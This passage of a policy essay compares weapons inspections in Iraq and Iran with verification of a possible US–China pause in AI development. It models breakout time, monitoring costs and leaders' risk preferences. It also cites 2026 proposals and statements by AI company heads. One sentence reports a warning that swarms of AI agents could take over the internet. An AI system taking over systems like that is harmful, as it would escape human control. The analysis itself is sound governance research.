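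Debs and Monteiro argue that missing information caused the war, since Washington would not have invaded if it had known that Iraq had no nuclear programme. Braut-Hegghammer's dilemma and the story about Iran explain why Iraq did not provide that information. Coe and Vaynman also begin with missing information, but they trace it to a conflict of interest, because Saddam was withholding access from a government that was trying to overthrow him. If Washington would have invaded even knowing that Iraq had no nuclear programme, the conflict of interest is enough to explain the war, and the two sides were close to deadlock.

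Washington's reaction to the inspectors in early 2003 is the best test of whether doubt about weapons was driving it towards war. If so, several months without a major discovery should have made it less certain, or at least willing to wait, but it invaded less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. Some Americans had never meant the inspections to find out whether Iraq had weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*, written before the inspectors returned, says that some supporters of war expected inspections to fail and wanted them as a trigger. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, cites press reports of American attacks on Blix from November 2002, when his team was just arriving.

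Even an American government that cared only about weapons might have refused to give Blix more time. The Wisconsin Project also noted that Saddam became interested in inspections only when he thought an invasion was likely, and Duelfer agrees that the United States could not have kept such a large army around Iraq for long. If it had sent the troops home while Blix continued, Saddam might have stopped cooperating, and he could not credibly promise to keep cooperating. Such a government would still have had to explain why it ignored the good news about the nuclear programme, the most dangerous of the suspected programmes.

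American leaders had wanted regime change for a decade without invading, so that desire alone cannot explain the timing of the war. Duelfer thinks Saddam might have stayed in power without the attacks of 11 September. The attacks may have made American leaders more afraid of what they did not know, or made it easier to win support for a war they already wanted, and the two effects are hard to separate.

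Over time, the conflict probably came to depend less on missing information and more on opposed interests. Before 1995 Iraq was cheating, as the inspectors rightly suspected, and better evidence of what it had would have been valuable to everyone else. After 1998 the two governments disagreed about whether Saddam should rule Iraq, which no inspection could settle. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam also wrongly assumed that the United States already knew he had no weapons, so he would have seen little point in proving it.

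### What the inspectors got right

The inspections did much to disarm Iraq, even though war followed. At *Disarming Iraq*, a panel the Arms Control Association held before the invasion, Daryl Kimball said that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated most of Iraq's banned weapons capabilities even though Iraq cooperated poorly. The Iraq Survey Group's findings support him, showing that aggressive inspections forced Saddam to admit to the nuclear programme and give up parts of it, and badly disrupted his work on long-range missiles. The inspectors also deserve some credit for the weapons that Iraq destroyed in secret, because Saddam wanted to escape the sanctions and feared that inspectors would find the weapons.

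Iraq's behaviour after the inspectors left in 1998 is further evidence that inspections had restrained it. Iraq sped up its missile programmes, authorised designs that broke the range limit and imported at least 380 rocket engines. But it was also earning far more from oil by then, so the inspectors' absence was not the only cause.

In 2003 the inspectors were more accurate about Iraq's weapons than the intelligence agencies were. ElBaradei was right about the nuclear programme, and UNMOVIC identified the one important banned weapon that Iraq had. Blix correctly said that Iraq had not accounted for its chemical and biological weapons, but he never said that it had none. The American agencies took the gap in the records to mean that Iraq had a stockpile. Inspectors had also made serious mistakes, including missing the bomb programme before 1991. They improved because they gained the right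 to visit undeclared sites and spent years learning how Iraq hid things.

Iraqi officials also learned from the inspections. Duelfer says UNSCOM assumed that only Saddam could order concealment, so it investigated the organisations closest to him. Those investigations taught Iraq which organisations to avoid using the next time, and made it harder to establish what had happened to the weapons.

### A defeated state and a peer

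Iraq is a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China. It was a weak country that had just lost a war, and it accepted inspectors under threat of force. It had no right to inspect American bases in return, and it could not withdraw without being punished. Neither the United States nor China could impose such terms on the other. China also has nuclear weapons, so a preventive war against it would be far more dangerous than the invasion of Iraq.

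These differences would make inspections between peers easier in some ways and harder in others. Peers would be less afraid that inspections were a prelude to invasion, and if one side misused them, the other could close its own sites in response. But neither could force the other to open a site. Even victors have had trouble forcing access. Keiger (2006) compares UNSCOM with the commission that inspected Germany after the First World War and finds that both lasted barely seven years. The victors in each case had not completely defeated the country they were inspecting, and they quarrelled among themselves about how to treat it.

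The cheater's dilemma could easily recur with AI. Suppose a state secretly trains a forbidden model, then changes its mind and deletes every copy before anyone notices. If it confesses, its rival will ask for proof that no copy survives, which will be hard to give because a model is much easier to copy and hide than a missile. If it keeps quiet and the rival later finds traces of the training run, the rival will doubt even an honest denial, as happened with Iraq. The two states could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand that inspectors would witness any deletion and that a prompt confession would carry a limited penalty. Iraq had neither assurance in 1991, and when it later told the truth about its missiles, it could not prove it.

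## Breakout time: how long verified compliance protects

In 2003 Iraq had no stockpile of mustard gas but could probably have made one within three to six months. This is an example of latency, where a state complies with an agreement but could quickly produce a forbidden capability. The three to six months were Iraq's breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the forbidden capability after it stops complying.

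Suppose Iraq had secretly started making the gas and needed 13 weeks to finish. If air strikes on the factory took two weeks to prepare and carry out, Iraq's enemies would have 11 weeks to discover the work and decide to bomb. Those 11 weeks are the response window, the time the other side has to act on a secret advance before it is too late. If inspectors noticed after five weeks, governments would have six weeks to decide. If the governments argued for eight, Iraq would have the gas before the strikes, even though the inspectors had detected the work in time.

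An agreement therefore protects its members only while

**time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to take effect < breakout time**

Better monitoring detects violations sooner, but it does not speed up decisions about how to respond, and it does not stop breakout time from shrinking while everyone complies.

### "After Detection—What?"

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. The next year he published an article titled "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's warning that a violator will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

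Iklé expected injured countries to find reasons for doing little. Other policies might seem more promising than punishing a breach that had already succeeded. World opinion would not help for long, because people forget. Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he doubted they would work at all without military measures behind them.

Iklé also thought it mattered what kind of military measures a country threatened. If it threatened only to rebuild the forces it would have had without the treaty, a cheat would risk very little, since it would gain if nobody caught it and end up level if somebody did. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country had to be visibly ready to do more, which meant spending more on defence and risking a more intense arms competition.

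Iklé meant his question as a practical one, though opponents of arms control sometimes cite it as if it had no answer. Some of the problems Roberts adds to it would be milder in an agreement between the United States and China. In treaties with many members, for example, most states have little reason to punish a violation that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Each party to a two-country AI agreement would be the main victim of the other's cheating and would have every reason to care. But Roberts also points out that a nuclear test either happens or does not, while later treaties regulate activities that differ only in degree from permitted ones. AI research is more like those activities, so governments that would rather not act can go on disputing the evidence.

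### How the Iran deal bought a year

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated at the time that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal was supposed to lengthen that to at least a year.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to around 4 percent for reactor fuel or 90 percent for a bomb. Breakout time depends on how much enrichment remains and how many centrifuges are available. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 standard units of enrichment work, and Iran's basic centrifuge did slightly less than one unit a year. The 2015 nuclear deal cut the number of installed centrifuges from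 about 19,000 to about 6,100 and allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, which would have needed about a year to make that amount from natural uranium.

That limit would have achieved much less on its own. Enriching uranium to reactor-fuel level takes almost three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so with enough uranium at that level, the same centrifuges could have produced the material for a bomb in three or four months. The deal therefore also capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and cut Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300, below the roughly 1,100 needed for a bomb.

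Inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants and would probably have noticed a breakout there within weeks, leaving other governments most of a year to decide and act. A secret plant would have been harder to find, so inspectors also monitored uranium mills and the production of centrifuge parts.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments, except that it twice slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water in 2016. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. More thorough inspections would not have answered either objection.

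Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. It brought in better centrifuges and in 2021 started enriching to 60 percent, a level that takes about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days. The deal had removed uranium and disconnected machines, but Iran's engineers still knew how to replace both.

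An inspector might well detect a 12-day breakout before it ended, but governments would have little time left to debate a response. They could still have acted later, because Iran would have needed months more to turn the material into a weapon. But that work needs no large plant and is easier to hide, so analysts usually measure breakout time only up to the point when a country has enough material for a weapon.

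### What the strikes did to the estimate

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Another war, which began on 28 February 2026, also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

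The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much remains or where it is. Iran has declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that no inspector has seen. According to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

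Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November 2026. Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

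The strikes presumably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also made it impossible for outsiders to calculate. If Iran can recover the 60 percent uranium, even 500 of its basic centrifuges could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in six or seven weeks. If it cannot, the same machines would need about a decade.

Like Open Skies, the deal worked technically but still collapsed. While it lasted, it gave other countries far more time to respond than they had before, mainly by removing uranium and centrifuges. Inspectors confirmed the removal. An AI agreement that relied on inspectors alone would not give countries comparable time.

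### What a paused laboratory keeps

A pause in training removes very little of a laboratory's ability to resume it. The laboratory's chips keep serving customers, and its managers can reassign them to training. Its researchers still know how to build the next model. Its saved models are like partly enriched uranium, because a new training run can start from them instead of from scratch.

Some of these assets also improve during the pause. Suppose a forbidden training run would occupy all of a laboratory's chips for 12 months. If the laboratory has four times as much computing power a year later, the run will take three months. If researchers elsewhere have also halved the computation needed to train the same model, it will take six weeks. A monitor would still see two laboratories that had obeyed the pause and had the same models as before.

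Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which close a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs more than six months to catch up. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time is

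**catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)**

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. Suppose the gap is 100 units. Copying closes 13.3 percent of it a month and the follower's own research adds 3.4 units. The follower is then moving at 16.7 units a month, so it is six months behind, but it needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped.

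If both countries then agree to pause, the gap stays at 100. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles research speed. A follower that cheats a year into the pause therefore does research twice as fast as it would have at the start. Under the formula, it catches up in about eight months instead of 12, or in about five if it waits another year. In Gan's full simulation, where research also speeds up as the follower's models improve, catching up takes 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

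### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

To find out when this breaks an agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If inspectors catch cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the open race.

A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if inspectors have about a 32 percent chance of detecting it before the cheater catches up. The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must inspect to keep that chance at 32 percent, and the more each country has to pay. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is what it gains from a pause compared with a race.

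| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost of inspectors reaches 1.5 when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

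Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to resume development | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
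| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matching the leader's safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable to both. The 31.8-month limit for cheaper monitoring is different because it marks the point where the model stops applying. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 it will end before a cheat could catch up.

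All these dates depend on assumed inputs, and none is a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values that the payoffs depend on. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario, not from measurements of China and the United States. The more robust result is that catch-up time falls during a pause if computing power keeps growing.

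The model assumes that the leader has lost as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In the same simulation, a leader that ignored the breach and resumed development on schedule at month 36 would still finish first, because its research is much faster. A secret advance by the follower is therefore dangerous only if the follower could use a temporary lead before the leader overtook it again.

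The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is also lower than most governments would accept. If that chance is 32 percent, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government that insisted on 90 percent would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing.

Gan also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. The secrets it exposes would be an additional cost.

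### Plan A's five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a proposal called Plan A, which its *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown". They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

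A five-year pause is far longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's example. Gan's figures, if extended, suggest that cooperation would fail after roughly three years even if monitoring cost half as much. But the example assumes that a cheater can secretly use all its research computing power, which Plan A tries to prevent. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

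If that estimate is right, Plan A easily passes the timing test for a hidden project, because inspectors could take years to find one and still be in time. That margin would shrink as chips and training methods improved, which Alexander gives as one reason the deal should not last for several decades.

A country could also break out openly, by expelling the auditors and taking over its own data centres. The other side would know within hours, so it would have almost all the available time to decide and respond, but that time might be short. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's view that, without a deal, AI would go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in two months. Plan A also calls for building many data centres during the slowdown, partly to run safety research. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that this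 computing power would greatly speed up an explosion in AI capabilities if the deal collapsed. He asks how bad it would be if the explosion went ten times faster, which would shorten two months to about six days.

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A's own analysis gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. The scenario needs the deal to last 11 years.

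### Deciding in advance

If a breakout takes days, governments need a response ready beforehand. McNamara recommended a similar preparation in 1961, spare capacity for producing Minuteman missiles, but he had more than two years to use it. Plan A's prepared response is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where the rival could reach them easily. If the deal dissolved, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres and China would destroy them before they were captured. The reverse would happen in Mongolia.

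This could reduce the time for a response to take effect to hours, leaving the time needed to decide as the weak point. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air and each side knows that the other can see them. A dangerous advance in AI might produce no such clear signal, only disagreement among experts. The critique also points out that a country whose economy depended less on AI could gain by triggering the destruction for reasons unrelated to safety.

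One of Plan A's creators replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better procedure. The creator also argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the current situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. That may be true once the arrangement exists, but a government deciding whether to join would be exposing much of its economy to its main rival without knowing what would count as a violation. Agreeing on specific triggers, such as the expulsion of auditors, would solve part of this problem, but it would not cover a research result that one side considered dangerous and the other harmless.

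### Limiting chips as well as training

In Gan's model, catch-up time shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that froze the stock of chips would remove that cause. A contributor to Plan A, commenting on its announcement, prefers this approach and thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms kept improving slowly.

Other commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement worry that someone will discover a training method that needs only modest hardware. Limits on chips would then fail, and each of the two governments could run a secret project that the other would have little chance of finding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore restricts chips, training and research together.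 It acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information.

Chip limits also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage over a rival with hundreds of millions of legal ones, but it might be decisive if the rival had dismantled most of its own. Plan A accepts a larger legal stock partly for this reason. Building more data centres helps against a hidden project but makes an open breakout faster, so the choice depends on which is the greater danger.

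### A right to restart

The only punishment in Gan's example is that the other country resumes development. Iklé would have called this restoration and expected it to deter very little. The threat works in the example because a race is much worse for both countries than a pause, so the payoff from cheating falls from 2.5 to 1.0 if the cheater is caught. It would not deter a state in deadlock.

The threat to resume racing also has to be credible. In the example, a country that discovers cheating resumes because it gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting. Those payoffs assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. In the scenario behind Gan's catch-up times, the chance is 80 percent. The leader would then rather wait than race, and a follower that knew this could cheat without fear, however good the inspectors were. A government that is very frightened of AI may therefore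 be eager to sign a pause but poor at enforcing it. In this scenario, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

A treaty could set an earlier date for resuming development, so that a country that cheated would have less time to catch up. This would sacrifice little safety in Gan's simulation, where the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a full-speed race, 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36 months. Most of the benefit comes in the first two years, which is roughly how long cooperation can last if both countries do the same safety research. These figures assume that the first country to complete its AI can stop the other's system from causing a disaster. If it cannot, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent in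 a race and 79 percent after a 24-month pause.

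## When leaders weigh catastrophe and defeat differently

In Gan's simulation, a government that expects a race to end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time would rather wait than resume it, even after catching its rival cheating. Another government could accept the same forecast and race anyway, because it would rather risk catastrophe than let its rival win. A better forecast would not narrow their disagreement.

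Leaders may disagree about racing because they differ on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, how bad a rival's victory would be, or how much risk is acceptable. These disagreements are easy to confuse. A president who says the country must not slow down might think the danger of catastrophe is small, or might think it is large but accept it to avoid defeat.

Evidence is most useful for estimating the probability of catastrophe. Tests, accidents and safety research can all change a leader's estimate, though nobody can measure how often superintelligence goes wrong before it is built. How bad defeat would be depends partly on whether the winner could disarm or coerce the loser, which is a factual question. It also depends on values, because people differ on how terrible it would be to live in a world dominated by Beijing or Washington.

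How much risk to accept is almost entirely a question of values. Suppose two leaders agree that racing has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a better expected result than pausing. One races, while the other refuses any gamble with more than a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. They have the same information and will keep disagreeing unless the estimate changes a great deal.

### A deal with someone who dreads defeat

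Set the value of winning at 1, catastrophe at 0 and a verified pause at 0.7. A leader believes that if a race avoids catastrophe, their side has a 60 percent chance of winning it. If r is the chance of catastrophe and v is the value of a rival's victory, racing is worth

**(1 − r) × (0.6 + 0.4v)**

A leader who sets v at 0.5 regards defeat as a serious loss but much better than catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (1 − r), which is better than the pause if the risk of catastrophe is below 12.5 percent.

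A leader who sets v at −0.5 regards defeat as worse than catastrophe, a view that Armstrong and colleagues excluded from their model of enmity between teams. Whatever the risk of catastrophe, this leader would still prefer a pause that is certain to hold, because a race carries a large chance of defeat and so is worth at most 0.4. But the leader would rather race than stop alone, however dangerous the technology, because stopping alone would give the rival a victory, worth −0.5, while racing is never worth less than 0.

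So a leader who thinks defeat is worse than catastrophe can still want a deal, but such a leader will not accept one-sided restraint and will care a lot about whether the pause is reliable. The table shows how likely a pause must be to hold before each leader prefers it to racing. It assumes that if the pause fails, the rival wins with a system that works safely.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Leader who can tolerate defeat (v = 0.5) | Leader who dreads defeat (v = −0.5) |
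|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prefers racing to any pause | 73% |
| 10% | Prefers racing to any pause | 72% |
| 20% | 70% | 68% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% |
| 40% | Prefers any pause to racing | 62% |

If the estimated risk of catastrophe rises from 10 to 30 percent, the leader who can tolerate defeat goes from rejecting even a perfect pause to accepting one that will probably fail. The same forecast barely affects the leader who dreads defeat, who still requires about a two-in-three chance that the pause will hold. If inspections raised that chance from 60 to 80 percent, this leader's decision would change at every level of risk in the table. Of the tools Forethought proposes, inspection may therefore be more useful than forecasting for persuading hawks.

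Beliefs about who is ahead also matter. If each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, at least one is overconfident, and a trusted assessment could correct that. If the leader who can tolerate defeat learned that the odds were even, that leader would prefer a pause once the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 7 percent, instead of 12.5 percent. But an assessment could also confirm a large lead. With a 90 percent chance of winning, even the leader who dreads defeat would prefer racing to a perfect pause until the risk of catastrophe reached about 18 percent.

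### What the two governments have said

President Trump has expressed great confidence in winning and little fear of catastrophe. IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reports a July 2026 interview in which he said that whoever was "number one" would win the race and that the United States was "substantially number one". He accepted the need for some guardrails but wanted as few as possible.

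On 13 September, the day after several company heads called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that critics were raising "things that won't happen". He said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He also argued that winning would help address the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In posts the next day, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said only China was happy about efforts to limit AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

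Someone with these beliefs would race under almost any values in the example. The beliefs don't show what Trump would do if he thought the danger was real, because he has not said how he would compare catastrophe with a Chinese victory. A skeptic who cites "whoever wins AI wins" as proof of deadlock is assuming how he would make that comparison.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on social media of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. His objection is mainly to the people giving the warning, and a leader who shares it may ignore their evidence without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

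The Chinese government's response to the September calls was similar in one respect. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served no one's interest. He called for "open and inclusive" AI development. But *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has proposed a global framework for governing AI.

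Guo was answering a question about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that proposed a slowdown along with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Beijing could reject that package because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or because the restrictions would keep it behind, so its reply is poor evidence of how it would respond to a pause on equal terms.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American restraint might not lead to a Chinese victory. In the example, if a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a leader who dreads defeat could stop without a treaty, provided they saw no more than a 28 percent chance that China would fail to hold back too. Evidence about Chinese intentions would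 be valuable to that leader, but Rosato would point out that it could not cover decisions Beijing has not yet made.

Public opinion is even harder to interpret. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which 61 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. That opposition could slow construction, but people can dislike a data centre for many local reasons, so the poll is very weak evidence of how voters would choose between a greater risk of catastrophe and a greater risk of Chinese dominance.

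### Fear of both outcomes

Amodei fears both catastrophe and defeat. In a September essay, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, and that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

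Amodei's plan is to slow down without giving up the lead. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety but keep its export controls. Amodei also welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, thinks this underestimates how long it will take to make AI safe. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the group argues that making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is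 serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing.

Amodei and Lifland therefore agree that the United States should not let China win. They disagree about how much a short slowdown can improve safety and whether a temporary pause would give up too much of the lead. Alignment research and better estimates of China's progress could narrow both disagreements. The example makes one-sided restraint look unacceptable because it assumes the rival will win. A leader who is far enough ahead can stop for a while without losing, though the pause uses up time the leader may need later.

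Employees of the AI companies had already made a request that people with quite different fears could support. Their open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked for tools that could slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The number had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

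The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up progress. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, which said the world would need to pace AI if acceleration became high enough "at some point in the future". Someone can want the ability to slow down without agreeing that it should be used now, or on what terms it should be used. The number of signatures is good evidence of shared concern inside the companies, but weaker evidence of support for any particular pause.

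### Four companies that agreed on the danger

The frontier companies are a test of what shared warnings can achieve, because their leaders understand the technology, acknowledge grave risks in public and can easily talk to one another. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). The four largest AI developers took nine hours to endorse a slowdown, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

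Altman wrote in a post, quoted by ABC News, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He added that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The promised measures may make development safer, but a company can pass every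 audit without slowing down.

Anthropic also took steps of its own, including admitting outside evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

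Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. One would expect this gap from a company in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's explanation is that Anthropic's current measures are first steps, which it hopes to formalise over time. Both explanations may be true, and a longer voluntary wait next year would support his.

Restraint may cost companies less money than they fear. Parekh notes that AI-related shares slipped after the September calls for a general slowdown, but Anthropic's rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced its own delay. A few hours of trading cannot show what a longer delay would cost, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

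The companies' experience supports the skeptics' claim that shared warnings are not enough to stop a race. Each of the four companies knew that the others had acknowledged the danger, and all agreed that a slower pace would be better. This information made an agreement easier to propose, but the companies still had no common limit on their pace and no way to punish a company that ignored one.

The test is imperfect. Only 11 weeks passed between Amodei's two essays, and a company head may exaggerate a willingness to slow down when nothing requires it. A government can also impose the same rules on all the companies, while the United States and China would have to build their own means of enforcement. If Congress imposed such rules and the companies complied, their September statements would look like the beginning of an effective agreement.

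### Is defeat overrated?

Leaders might accept more restraint if they thought losing an AI race was survivable. James Fearon makes the best case for this in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of those that survived. Fearon thinks AGI could do neither reliably against a well-prepared opponent. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. The attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so it could not be sure the attack would work, even with a very capable AI. A country with a huge economic and conventional military lead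 still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

If Fearon is right, a leader who sets v at −0.5 overestimates how bad a rival's victory would be. But in the example, raising v alone makes racing more attractive compared with a pause, because losing the race matters less. The leader with v at 0.5 races at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, while the one with v at −0.5 would prefer a reliable pause.

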